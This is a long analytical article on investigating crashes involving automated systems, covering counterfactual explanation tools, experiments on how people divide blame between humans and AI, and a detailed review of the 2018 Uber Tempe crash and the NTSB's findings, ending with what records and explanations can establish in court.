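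CEMA identified the same main causes when the researchers raised the number of vehicles to 20, and gave similar answers when they used fewer simulations or made the predictions less accurate. The researchers judged its answers correct because the answers matched expert explanations published with the car's planning system. Stefano Albrecht co-wrote both papers, so the comparison shows that CEMA's explanations match those of people who know the planner, but an independent expert might have described the scenes differently.

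CEMA also relies on correlations within its simulations. Cars normally slow down before they turn, so the two actions usually appear together, and CEMA may not reliably separate their effects. A passenger would hardly care about the difference, but an insurer might if the other driver braked without turning.

For an accident, rare events are the bigger problem. Suppose an investigator asks why the shuttle kept its speed, and the simulator correctly gives a pedestrian a 0.002 chance of stepping out. The chance that at least one of 100 simulations includes a pedestrian is

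1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18.

So in about four out of five investigations, no pedestrian would appear in any of the 100 simulations. The tool would report that keeping speed saved time and caused no collisions, which would be true of those runs but would not help the inquiry. Gyevnar and colleagues raise the chance of unlikely behaviour by other vehicles so that it appears in the simulations. An investigator would have to do the same for hidden pedestrians, and would first need to know that the simulations lacked them.

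Gyevnar and colleagues tested the explanations in two surveys. In the first, 54 people watched animations of four scenes and explained the car's behaviour in their own words. In the second, 200 people rated CEMA's explanations and the best of the human ones on a five-point scale. They rated CEMA's about as highly as the human ones, and 0.22 points higher when the survey didn't highlight which explanations came from CEMA. People who had seen explanations also trusted self-driving cars slightly more. Neither survey tested whether anyone became better at recognising a bad decision.

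### Writing the causes down as equations

An investigator can also write a causal model, with a variable for each factor and equations that connect them. Gyevnar and colleagues decided against using one for traffic. They argue that it would need too many factors for people to read and might need frequent recalculation as the situation changes. They cite a single-agent example by Nashed and colleagues, who build the causal model from how an agent solves a Markov decision process (a decision problem described by its situations, actions, chances of each result, and rewards).

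A very small model of this kind shows what an investigator could learn from it. Recall shuttle B, which wrongly predicted that pedestrians would almost never step out, and whose developer had set a penalty of 1,000 points for a collision. Without the risk of a collision, keeping speed is worth 7.0 points and slowing 5.3. An investigator can correct the prediction, double the penalty, or do both:

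| Change to shuttle B | Value of keeping speed | Value of slowing | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0 | 5.3 | Keeps speed |
| Correct prediction | 6.0 | 5.2 | Keeps speed |
| Double the penalty | 7.0 | 5.3 | Keeps speed |
| Both | 5.0 | 5.1 | Slows |

Neither change alone makes the shuttle slow down, so an investigator who made one change at a time would find neither the prediction nor the penalty at fault. The but-for test gave the same result for the software and the broken emergency brake.

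The equations make these relationships easy to see, and a reviewer with a calculator could check the table. But if the manufacturer left out the penalty and treated it as fixed, the investigator would never find that changing it, together with a correct prediction, makes the shuttle slow down.

### Checking the simulator and choosing the question

An untrained reviewer can't inspect a simulator's code, but can ask to see it reproduce the recorded accident with nothing changed. The same check exposed the mismatched replays of software agents. In soid, the question "Did the car decide to move?" serves as this check. If the supplied program, given the logged inputs, would not have moved the car, then either the program or the log is wrong. Passing the check doesn't rule out a mismatch, because an altered program could still make the same decision at that moment.

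A simulator that passes this test may still be unreliable about the alternative. It can replay a recorded collision perfectly and still be unrealistic about how a pedestrian reacts to a slower shuttle. A learned world model is particularly doubtful here. Singh and colleagues note that both of their networks depend on what the agent experienced in training, and may predict badly in situations it rarely met, which may well include an accident. Such a model is good evidence of what the agent had learned to expect, so it can reveal a fault in the agent's predictions, but it may repeat that fault when used to work out what would really have happened.

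Even with a reliable simulator, someone would still have to choose which question to ask. In the junction crash, soid can prove that the standard car would have stayed still in at least one case if the other car had signalled differently. A lawyer for the manufacturer would use this to blame the other driver, whose signal was misleading. It is also true that the crash would not have happened if the self-driving car had waited for the car with the right of way. A solver can't determine which statement belongs in the report, because that depends on the standard of driving the reviewer applies.

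The investigator using soid decides when to stop asking questions, and that choice also matters. After the question about turn signals, the impatient car and the pathological car look exactly the same. The investigator has to ask about the other car's position to tell them apart, so a manufacturer with a pathological car would benefit from ending the investigation before that question.

Courts have long dealt with selective questions by letting the other side ask its own. That could work here if both sides could use the same copy of the program and the same simulator, and if the record included every question and answer, including those that didn't help the side that asked. An inquiry could also choose some of the questions before anyone saw the answers, such as how far back to look and which alternatives a careful driver would have considered. Someone who knows the road could help write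 those questions without training in machine learning, but an independent expert would still need to confirm that the simulator was fit to answer them.

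## How untrained people divide blame between humans and machines

People can agree on what a human and a machine did and still have to decide how much to blame each. Psychologists usually study these decisions by giving people a short story in which something goes wrong and asking them to rate each party's blame, responsibility or causal role. Unlike answers about a planted bug, these ratings can't be marked right or wrong. But if researchers change only who or what made the mistake and the ratings change, people are evidently judging more than the conduct.

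### When the driver and the car both make a mistake

*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020) described cars with two drivers. The primary driver drives, and the secondary driver watches and should step in if the primary driver makes an error. In some stories, the primary driver was on a safe course until the secondary driver swerved into a pedestrian. In others, both drivers stayed on course and the car killed a pedestrian whom either could have avoided. The second kind resembles the 2018 Uber crash.

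Participants rated both drivers from 0 to 100. When only one had made a mistake, they gave that driver much higher ratings, by 64 points in the first experiment, and it hardly mattered whether the driver was human. When a human and a machine had both made the mistake, participants consistently blamed the human more:

| Participants | Story | Extra blame for the human, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 786 | Both drivers fail to avoid a pedestrian | 16.9 |
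| 382 | The same | 17.5 |
| 389 | Both fail to choose hitting one pedestrian over hitting five | 3.6 |
| 375 | Both fail to avoid a pedestrian, told as a newspaper article | 10.7 |
| 2,000, representative of the US population | The same article format | 2.6 |

People seem to blame a machine driver less when a human is also in the car. Participants gave a machine primary driver 57 points of blame when a human was supposed to be watching and 68 when another machine was, though the primary driver behaved identically in both cases. The shuttle's manufacturer might therefore have received less blame for the same software if an attendant with an emergency button had been on board.

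Awad and colleagues warn that juries may be too lenient with manufacturers, and suggest national safety rules in case lawsuits don't put enough pressure on these companies. The representative sample supports this only weakly. Its 2.6-point gap is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.003), and 33 of 40 demographic groups differed in the same direction, but the gap is very small. The same article format produced a gap four times as large with the 375 people, so the size of the effect depends a lot on who is answering.

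### After the machine hands over control

A self-driving car may prompt the driver to take over in a situation it can't handle. Avery, in *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*, asked 30 Americans eligible for jury service to judge 16 accidents that followed such a handover. On a scale from 0 (definitely the human driver's fault) to 100 (definitely the AI's), the average answer was 12.5. Two more groups of 30 could blame the AI's developers or the company that made it, instead of the AI, and their averages were 12.5 and 15.4, respectively.

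Some of these answers are reasonable because the human in the story had been driving for half an hour or more, but others are harder to defend because the car handed over control moments before the accident. Avery cites decades of research showing that people perform poorly when they suddenly have to take over, partly because they have stopped paying attention and are out of practice. Yet none of the 16 accidents had an average above 28 in the group that could blame the AI.

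Another 35 people each read about one accident and answered separate questions about fault, blame, legal liability and several kinds of cause. Avery defined "factual cause" using the but-for test. By that test, the handover and the human's driving could both be causes, but participants still pointed mostly to the human, and their answers to the different questions were much the same. The group was too small to reveal subtle differences, but when laypeople are asked whether a decision contributed to an accident, they may really be giving their opinion about blame.

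Avery also tested whether people blame whoever receives control, regardless of where it came from. In this test, 130 people read a story about a judge who followed a recommendation to set a Black defendant's bail at $40,000, when $5,000 would have been more usual. In the story, researchers later suspected racial bias. On a scale from 0 (the judge's fault) to 100 (the adviser's fault), the average rating was 37.6 when the adviser was an AI and 46.8 when it was a human expert. The rating for the human expert was not reliably different from an even split.

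Participants also thought the AI had much less capacity for moral judgement than either human, and they tended to find more fault with those they considered morally capable. Avery suggests that this explains the results, which is plausible, but a correlation isn't enough to establish it. None of the driving stories had one human hand over to another, so much of the blame there may have fallen on the driver simply for being at the wheel when the car crashed.

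A short briefing brought the average division of blame in the bail story close to even. Of 80 new participants, half also read that research shows handovers set the recipient up for failure. Their average was 49.4, compared with 38.3 for the others (p = 0.04). The briefing almost told participants what to think, and an even split isn't necessarily the right answer. But the result suggests that expert evidence about handovers could sway a jury.

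### A warning system with and without the AI label

In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023) asked 746 people to read about a driver with an AI assistant that could give warnings by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel, but never controlled the car. In some stories the assistant was inactive. Participants rated how responsible the driver and the assistant were for a crash, or for avoiding one, on a scale from −100 to 100.

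After a crash, participants rated an active assistant 47 points more responsible than an inactive one, and rated the driver 28 points less responsible when the assistant was active. They still considered the driver much more responsible than the assistant, by 68 points. Whether the assistant could speak made no difference, and most participants agreed that it was only a tool.

Another 194 people read the crash stories without any mention of AI. This time, the warning device's responsibility rating did not rise when the device was active, and it appears to have fallen by about 14 points. Longin and colleagues conclude that drivers share responsibility with a device that has AI but not with a mechanical one.

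That is convincing for the device's rating but less so for the driver's. The driver's rating still fell by an average of 17 points when the mechanical device was active. The paper's main statistical model showed no reliable change, but the reported 95% confidence interval for that drop runs from about 6 to 29 points, which excludes zero. The two experiments also recruited people separately, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Still, a lawyer who calls an ordinary warning device "AI" may lead a jury to treat it more like a second driver.

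### Why people blame humans for choices and machines for time at the wheel

Most of these stories involve only one or two key moments. *Towards a computational model of responsibility judgments in sequential human-AI collaboration* (Tsirtsis, Gomez-Rodriguez and Gerstenberg, 2024) uses a task in which the decisions build on one another. A human, Jane, and an AI share a car and have to reach her workplace in time. Jane knows which roads are closed but not which are congested, while the AI knows which are congested but not which are closed. Either may start driving. At some point the AI asks Jane who should drive the rest of the way, and she decides.

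Fifty people watched 16 of these journeys, all of which ended too late, and rated each party's responsibility from 0 to 100. The researchers predicted Jane's rating with the formula

responsibility = a + b·E + c·P + d·E·P.

E is how strongly one would have expected Jane to make the other choice, given what she knew. P is the chance that the other choice would have got them there on time, given the actual roads, including anything she didn't know about them. A computer estimates both by simulating the journey many times. The researchers then fit the numbers a to d to the participants' ratings.

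To calculate E, the model compares Jane's estimates of success. If she thought her actual choice had a chance p and the other choice a chance q, then

E = e^(8q) / (e^(8p) + e^(8q)).

Suppose Jane insisted on driving when she thought she had a 50% chance of arriving on time and the AI had a 75% chance. E is about 0.88, because almost anyone with her information would have let the AI drive. If she had thought she had a 75% chance and the AI had a 50% chance, E would be about 0.12.

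The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.83 with the average ratings of Jane across the 16 journeys, where 1 would be a perfect match. A simpler model that used only how long she drove had a correlation of 0.38. A version with E alone predicted nearly as well as the full model, while a version with P alone did worst of the six models compared. So people judged Jane mainly by whether she had made a sensible choice with the information she had, which is close to what a reviewer should ask when looking for fault.

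People judged the AI differently from Jane. The researchers expected the AI's responsibility rating to depend on whether the car would have arrived on time without the AI's help, and on how much responsibility was left after Jane's share. That model's predictions had a correlation of 0.64 with people's ratings. The length of time the AI had driven correlated much more strongly, at 0.96, although the AI's ratings didn't vary much between journeys.

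If people judged the shuttle by how long it drove, they would overlook its early choice of speed, which carries most of the blame under the formal rules. But the experiment may have encouraged people to count the AI's driving time, because only Jane decided who should drive, so people had no comparable choice by the AI to criticise.

The averages also hide a lot of disagreement. When Tsirtsis and colleagues tested which model best fitted each person's ratings of Jane, the one based on time at the wheel fitted best for 21 of the 50 people, and the full formula for only three. Reviewers on a panel could therefore agree on a score while using quite different criteria.

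### Whether an explanation changes who gets the blame

Some scholars argue that AI systems should explain their decisions so that people can hold humans accountable for the harm those systems cause. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) tested part of this argument in three experiments with 1,153 people in total.

In the first study, 209 people read that a company's AI had rejected Taylor, an applicant for a software developer job. The AI either gave no reason, said she lacked experience, or said it had rejected her because she was a woman. Participants rated how much blame the AI, its developer and the company deserved. The explanation about experience did not change the blame given to any of the three. The openly sexist explanation increased blame of the AI's developer and, to a lesser extent, the company, but not of the AI.

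The other experiments, with 406 and 538 people, were set in a hospital where an AI decided how urgently patients needed care. Ordinary explanations again made no reliable difference compared with no explanation, while discriminatory ones increased blame of the developer most. In the last experiment, the discriminatory explanations included a patient's race in a decision about kidney disease, where doctors may lawfully use race as a factor. The effect therefore also occurred with reasons that a real hospital might give.

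Blame depended on whether the explanation revealed something objectionable, which counts against the idea that an explanation by itself directs blame towards humans. An explanation could still help a court hold a company accountable, even if it changed nobody's feelings about blame. The explanations in these experiments were one sentence long, so the results don't show how a detailed account of a vehicle's predictions would affect blame.

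These findings suggest a risk for inquiries. If an AI rejected Taylor because of her sex but its stated reason was her lack of experience, people would probably blame its developer less, because they could judge only the stated reason. A developer has some control over which reasons its system reports and would benefit from harmless ones. Lima and colleagues warn that those in power might use explanations to shift responsibility away from themselves.

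How much participants blamed the AI depended heavily on their views about blaming machines. Those who wrote that software can't deserve blame gave it almost none, while those who stressed its role in the decision blamed it about as much as they blamed the humans. The experimental conditions alone accounted for about 3% of the variation in these ratings, and adding participants' written reasons raised this to about 44%. The comparison is somewhat circular, because people were explaining ratings they had just given. Even so, a high blame rating for the AI may reflect the rater's views more than the system's behavior.

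### When people blame the machine more

Other experiments have found people willing to hold a machine responsible. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* (2026), 300 people read about a legal decision with a low, moderate or high level of AI involvement. Ratings of the human's responsibility fell from 5.56 at the low level to 3.87 at the high level on a seven-point scale, while ratings of the AI's rose from 1.99 to 4.76. The human also had less authority in the stories with more AI involvement, so people may simply have assigned responsibility to whoever had control.

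*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) separates a party's role from whether it is a human or an AI. The researchers wrote a story about hacking in which one party gave instructions and the other carried them out, then swapped the human and the AI. When the AI had a medium degree of autonomy, participants put more blame on whichever party did the hacking, whether it was the human or the AI.

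This doesn't necessarily contradict the results for shared cars. In the stories where Awad and colleagues found that people blamed the human more, both drivers failed to swerve, so neither had clearly given an instruction that the other carried out. People may blame whichever party plainly did the harmful thing, but lean towards blaming the human when both failed to prevent it. No experiment described here tested this by varying both factors at once.

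People can also judge differently when the work is their own. In *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* (2026), students who used ChatGPT tended to take credit for correct answers and blame the AI for errors. Guided reflection reduced this tendency. An investigator who interviews a driver or nurse about an AI system can expect them to be similarly tempted to blame it, even if outsiders would blame the human.

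*Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) proposes treating blame of an AI as information about what went wrong among the people, organisations and software involved. It discusses a lawsuit alleging that nH Predict, a tool used by the American health insurer UnitedHealth, denied care that doctors had approved. The lawsuit also alleges that the company knew the tool had a 90% error rate but kept using it because fewer than 1% of patients would appeal. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says the tool was only a guide and human reviewers made every coverage decision.

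Patients who blame the tool may be wrong about who made the final decision, but their complaints give an investigator good reason to check how often the human reviewers overruled it. If the reviewers hardly ever did, the company's statement could be true and still reveal little about who was really deciding. This is a sensible use of public blame because the inquiry still has to establish the facts.

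Public reactions to real incidents offer a partial check on the experiments. *Blame attribution in human-AI and human-only systems* analysed Twitter posts and found that people often held AI responsible for bad outcomes but judged humans by their intentions. People also blamed the data behind biased systems, an answer that a study asking only about a driver and a car would miss. However, people who post about an incident are unlikely to be typical of the public and may know very little about what happened.

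The five main research teams tested members of the public recruited online, not accident investigators. Most participants also worked under very different conditions from a professional investigator, because the stories were short and the researchers had already settled the facts, such as whether the car could have avoided the pedestrian. The teams' results are more relevant to juries, but jurors hear evidence from both sides and discuss it before they decide, which might correct a bias or strengthen it.

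### Hindsight bias and outcome bias

Hindsight bias makes an event seem more predictable than it was, while outcome bias makes people judge a decision by how it turned out. A reviewer can show outcome bias without hindsight bias. For example, they might accept that the shuttle's risk per pass was only 1 in 1,000, but call its speed reckless after a collision and acceptable after a near miss.

Lima and colleagues varied the outcome in their hospital stories. The AI always classed the patient as non-critical, and after a long wait she either died or saw a doctor and received medication. Participants blamed the AI, its developer and the hospital more when she died. The effect was largest for the hospital, where the outcome accounted for about 7% to 8% of the variation in blame.

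This looks like outcome bias, but it may be partly sensible. The patient's death is evidence that she was seriously ill, and therefore that the AI's classification was wrong. People may also think blame should depend partly on the harm done. A reviewer deciding whether the classification was faulty would need to know what the AI could have detected when the patient arrived.

Longin and colleagues found a much larger effect in the opposite direction. Participants rated an active AI assistant 86 points more responsible for avoiding a crash than for having one, while the driver's rating hardly changed. The paper calls this an outcome bias, but giving the assistant more credit than blame seems quite reasonable. An assistant that gives a good warning helps to prevent the crash if the driver responds, and has done nothing wrong if the driver doesn't.

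The shared-car journeys provide a cleaner test. Tsirtsis and colleagues made pairs of journeys that looked the same, except that in one, Jane's other choice would have succeeded because a road she couldn't see was clear. On average, participants held her 6.5 points more responsible when that road was clear. The 95% interval ran from about −1 to 14, so the true effect could be zero. These participants seem to have been fairly good at judging a decision by what the person knew, at least when the display showed them exactly what that was.

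None of these three experiments measured hindsight bias, because none compared how predictable an event seemed to people who knew the outcome and to people who didn't. They also don't show how to reduce either bias. Avery's briefing changed how people divided fault between a judge and an AI, and guided reflection made students less likely to blame ChatGPT for their errors, but neither result shows that a warning about hindsight would help an accident investigator.

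An inquiry could instead hide the outcome from some of its reviewers. They could watch the shuttle approach the van, with the recording stopped before the pedestrian appears, and say whether the shuttle should slow down. The clip would have to be mixed with clips of uneventful passes, since a reviewer who sees only one clip will guess that something went wrong. This would work only for the early decision about whether to slow down, because anyone judging the braking has to see the pedestrian.

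## What records and explanations can establish in an investigation

The researchers in the blame experiments settled the facts in advance, but investigators have to establish them, usually from records and explanations that the system's developer supplies. The crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, is a good case for examining how much such material can establish, because the official report sets out what the car's software computed from moment to moment.

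### Six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road at a point with no crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 44 mph. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if necessary. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) lists how the software classified Herzberg and where it expected her to go:

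| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Staying still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Staying still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Alternating between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Staying still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane next to the car's |
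| 1.5 | Unknown object | Staying still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Whenever the software changed its classification of the woman walking across the road, it discarded the record of where she had been. It treated unknown objects as stationary, generally predicted that vehicles and bicycles would travel along their lanes, and was not built to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. It therefore processed her as a series of new objects, and for about four seconds it did not place any of them in the car's path.

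The system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip, so a reviewer who asked only for the error log would have found nothing wrong.

The speed log could also mislead a reviewer into thinking the car was reacting to Herzberg. It shows the car slowing from 44.7 mph to 40.5 mph between 2.7 and 0.2 seconds before impact, but only the record of the car's plans shows that it had begun slowing for a right turn on its route.

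The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed it to hold back emergency braking for one second, in case the alarm was false or the operator took over. The company called this "action suppression", and the operator got no alert when it began. After that second, the software would brake as hard as its settings allowed if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow gradually. It sounded the alert 0.2 seconds before impact.

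The published figures suggest that another setting mattered too, although the suppressed second looks like the decisive mistake. Uber limited the car's deceleration to 7 m/s² and the rate at which deceleration could build up to 5 m/s³. Starting from no braking, the car would have needed 7 / 5 = 1.4 seconds to reach the permitted maximum, but it had only 1.2 seconds before impact.

By a rough estimate, removing the suppression alone would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to between 30 and 35 mph. Removing the limits as well would have made a much larger difference. The car was about 73 feet from the point of impact and needed about 68 feet to stop at the deceleration police found possible on that road, about 9 m/s². The time brakes take to build up force might have used up that small margin, but the car would still have hit her at a much lower speed. Removing only the limits would have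 barely reduced the impact speed, because the suppression left 0.2 seconds for braking. As with the shuttle's software and its broken emergency brake, a reviewer who changed one thing at a time would underestimate the effects of both the suppression and the limits.

Correcting the earlier errors would have left far more time to avoid the crash. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changed and to account for people crossing the road anywhere. Uber also simulated the crash with a September 2018 version of the software and reported that this version would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact and prevented the collision.

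### The evidence behind the timeline

Uber supplied most of the data, including a playback of the sensor information that the investigators had requested. The NTSB could check some of it against data from Volvo's modules, which had separately recorded the car's movements around the time of impact, and the two sets agreed. But the NTSB could not use Volvo's data to confirm how Uber's software had classified Herzberg, so that part of the timeline depends on Uber's records.

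Other evidence contradicted the operator, who told investigators that she had been using the tablet on which operators noted unusual events. The tablet's log showed no alerts and no input from her just before the crash, and records from a video service showed that her phone had been streaming throughout the trip. An inward-facing camera showed that she spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone.

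The outward-facing video could have misled a reviewer. Herzberg becomes visible in it only about two seconds before impact, which makes the crash look nearly unavoidable, so a jury shown only the video might have excused both the operator and the software. Investigators visited the site at the same time of night and found that people could see considerably better there than the recording suggested. They also found nothing that would have blocked the operator's view.

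To judge what an attentive driver could have done, the NTSB considered the moment the sensors first detected Herzberg, but the car was then coming out of a curve, where drivers do not usually look beyond their own lane. It therefore also considered the start of the straight section, 3.9 seconds and 243 feet before impact. It calculated that a driver who braked fully within 1.9 seconds of reaching the straight section would have stopped in time.

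This estimate looks cautious. It appears to subtract the 2.1 seconds needed to stop from the time before impact, but a braking car covers only about half the distance it would cover at full speed in that time. Based on distance, the operator could have waited about 2.6 seconds before braking. An attentive operator would probably have had time to react under either estimate.

Volvo simulated how its emergency braking, which was disabled during the crash, would have performed. It varied Herzberg's walking speed and angle to create 20 versions of the crash. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. These results depend on perfect sensors and a pedestrian who walks in a straight line at a steady speed. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, repeated the conditions on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle. The standard Volvo either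 avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. A physical test by another organisation gives a reviewer much better reason to believe the simulation.

### Probable cause and contributing factors

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone had distracted her. It found that Uber contributed by inadequately assessing safety risks, overseeing operators ineffectively and failing to deal with automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. It attributed all three failures to the company's inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

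Critics could argue from this wording that the inquiry centred on the operator, who was the last person able to prevent the crash and probably had the least influence over how the system worked. People already tend to blame the human when a human and a machine both make mistakes. The probable-cause statement also lists no decision by the software, so someone reading only that statement would not learn that the car had detected Herzberg more than five seconds before hitting her.

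The full report answers much of this criticism. Of its 19 findings, 11 concern Uber's system, its management or the changes it made after the crash, and two concern the operator's attention. One of those two describes her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. The report cites consistent research showing that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, especially when failures are rare. None of its six recommendations is addressed to vehicle operators.

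The evidence against the company includes its decision, about five months before the crash, to reduce the crew of each car from two people to one. The company also rarely reviewed footage from the cameras it had pointed at the operators. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, so it had reason to expect the behaviour that preceded this crash.

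There is still a good argument for naming the operator first. Uber's design relied on her to prevent a collision in an emergency, but she was watching a video, and an attentive person would probably have avoided the crash. But Volvo's braking system, or software that kept track of where Herzberg had been, would probably have avoided it too. So a but-for test, which asks whether the crash would have happened without a given failure, can't explain why the operator's inattention is the probable cause and the company's failures are contributing factors.

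The report also applies a lenient standard to the software. It describes recognising objects as a challenging task for any automated driving system, treats failures as expected in a system under development, and criticises Uber mainly for not managing them. That standard is sensible for preventing accidents, but a lawyer who has to show that a product was defective may need a more definite answer about the software.

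The lawyer can't present the NTSB's conclusion in court, because US law bars the use of any part of its report in a civil claim for damages arising from the accident.

### Recording a decision before anyone questions it

Human decision-makers can usually give some account of their reasons afterwards, though it may be unreliable. Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, point out that an AI system stores nothing about a decision unless its designers arrange for it to do so. The team, which included lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, recommends storing enough data from each decision to reconstruct and test it later. The Tempe investigation gives a good idea of what that requires:

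- what the sensors detected and how the software interpreted it, because the raw video alone would not have revealed the changing classifications
- the exact software version, which in this case also showed that the rest of Uber's Volvo fleet used the same system
- the actions the software considered, including any it gave up. At 1.5 seconds the car planned to steer around Herzberg, but 0.3 seconds later this was no longer possible
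- the settings that limited what it could do, such as the one-second suppression and the braking limits
- every transfer of control, with a time precise enough to show who was in charge.

Even a detailed record can leave the timing of a handover of control uncertain. The Tempe operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, and a slight communication delay made it unclear whether the car had already begun its gradual slowdown. This hardly affected the outcome, but if a handover happened two or three seconds before a crash, similar uncertainty about timing could make it unclear who was driving.

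Records also need to use terms that a reviewer can understand. A self-driving car receives measurements and pixels, which its developer has to train it to translate into concepts such as "cyclist". Doshi-Velez and colleagues consider this fairly straightforward when a regulator specifies the terms in advance. In a lawsuit, however, the important terms may become clear only after the event. Someone investigating the shuttle might want to know whether it detected that the van blocked its view, but the log can't show this directly if nobody trained the software to represent "blocked view".

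Doshi-Velez and colleagues mention that when records are missing, a court may draw an inference against the party that could have supplied the information, or hold a company liable for unreasonable record-keeping. These measures give companies an incentive to keep records but can't recover the missing facts.

At the time of the Tempe report, US federal policy did little to guarantee such records. Guidance from 2017 listed data recording among 12 safety elements for automated vehicles, but developers did not have to follow it or submit a safety assessment. The NTSB recommended making the assessments mandatory and having the federal regulator evaluate them.

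### Explanations as evidence in court

Explaining one decision is only one way to hold the makers of an AI system to account. Doshi-Velez and colleagues compare it with statistical evidence about the system's performance and with formal guarantees, or proofs that a system follows a stated rule.

Statistics can show that a system is safer than human drivers or treats one group worse than another, but they can't establish who was to blame for a particular decision. Before the Tempe crash, for example, Uber's test cars had travelled the same route about 50,000 times. In the roughly 18 months before the crash, the company recorded 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode across its fleet, and in 33 of them another vehicle had struck the test car. Those figures could have reassured a regulator, even though the software didn't properly account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

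A formal guarantee can be much stronger, as the proofs from soid show, but it applies only where someone can state the problem and the conditions exactly, which is rarely possible on a street. Doshi-Velez and colleagues therefore see explanation as most useful when nobody can fully specify in advance what the system should do and its inputs may be wrong.

They argue that, to be useful in law, an explanation should answer at least one of three questions: What were the main factors in the decision? Would changing a particular factor have changed it? Why did two similar cases get different decisions? None of these requires a reviewer to follow every calculation inside the system. For example, an investigator can find out whether race affected a loan decision by changing only the applicant's race and running the program again.

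The answers help with different parts of a legal claim. In a negligence case, the injured person generally has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and failed to meet it, and that this failure caused the harm. An explanation can show what the company's system did, which the court can compare with the required standard, but it can't establish whether a duty existed. In Tempe, the rule that discarded Herzberg's history is evidence of how the company designed its software. A court would still have to judge whether a reasonable company would have tested such software on that road.

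To establish causation, an explanation has to support a claim about what would have happened otherwise. Someone has to show both that the software changed its classification several times and that, with a stable history, it would have predicted the pedestrian's path and braked early enough. Uber's simulation supports that claim but does not isolate the cause, because the new software differed from the old in several ways.

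A product-liability claim may need less explanation. As Doshi-Velez and colleagues describe US law, someone injured by a poorly designed product can recover damages without showing how the manufacturer chose the design. The company's good reasons for suppressing false alarms would then be no defence, though the claimant would still have to establish the design problem and its connection to the injury.

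Doshi-Velez and colleagues recommend that, for now, the law require explanations from AI systems wherever it would require them from a human. This would stop companies from avoiding questions by handing decisions to software. Requiring an explanation for every decision would be expensive, and it could push designers towards less accurate systems that are easier to explain. Their rule is a reasonable minimum, but a human standard may be too low for a machine. A developer can design a car to record every object it detects and every manoeuvre it evaluates, which is more than a human driver could report.

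### Checking an explanation against the system

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reports what actually produced the decision. Doshi-Velez and colleagues offer a partial test. They treat the explanation as a simple rule that predicts the system's decisions, then compare the two in situations close to the original one. In their terms, an explanation is locally faithful if the rule and the system continue to agree when someone makes small changes to the input. A reviewer could express the result as

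faithfulness = situations in which the rule and the system agree / situations tested.

Suppose the shuttle's manufacturer explains that the vehicle slows whenever it detects someone on the pavement. An investigator tests 100 variations of the street, and the explanation correctly predicts the shuttle's behaviour in 95. If the five errors all involve a parked van, the explanation fails in exactly the situation under investigation. The reviewer therefore needs the list of failures as well as the score, and some say in which variations to test.

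The test also works less well if a system's decisions are unstable. Doshi-Velez and colleagues expect systems to have fairly simple boundaries between decisions, because designers don't want tiny changes in the input to have large effects. Yet in Tempe the classification switched several times between "vehicle" and "unknown object" in just over a second, so an explanation that was accurate at one moment might have been wrong a few tenths of a second later.

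An accurate record of events may not explain what caused them. The NTSB could show that the software classified Herzberg at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and how each classification affected its prediction of her path through rules that Uber's engineers could describe. The lack of a crosswalk explains why the software did not predict that she would cross, but not why it classified her as a bicycle at one moment and an unknown object at another. Explaining that would require examining the classifier itself.

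A company's first explanation may also be incomplete. Urbanism Next's *Preliminary Report Highway HWY18MH010* summarises the NTSB's early findings, which included Uber's statement that emergency braking was not enabled while the computer was driving. But according to the final report, the car could brake up to a limit after one second if that would still prevent the crash. The early account was broadly right about what the car failed to do, but a reviewer who relied on it would have missed the rule against braking only to make an unavoidable crash less severe. That rule became the subject of a separate finding.

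An independent explanation tool would reduce dependence on the developer. Doshi-Velez and colleagues suggest that separate companies could specialise in building such tools. Those companies would still need the right program, authentic inputs and permission to run tests.

### When a system appears to give reasons

Some researchers worry that even accurate explanations could weaken accountability. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022), in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, start from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's view that blame is a response to a person's reasons. If an AI system appears to give reasons for what it did, people may treat it as something that can deserve blame and pay less attention to the company that built it.

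Lima and colleagues also fear that explanations could shift responsibility onto the people affected by a decision. If a bank's system tells a rejected applicant that a higher income would have secured the loan, she can seem responsible for the rejection, though she had no control over how the system weighed her income. Developers could exploit both effects to escape responsibility. Lima and colleagues therefore prefer systems that people can understand directly, along with binding regulation of the companies that develop them.

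A year later, some of the same researchers published experiments that give only limited support to the first fear, because none of the explanations they tested reliably reduced blame of the developer. Companies might still deflect blame with more persuasive explanations.

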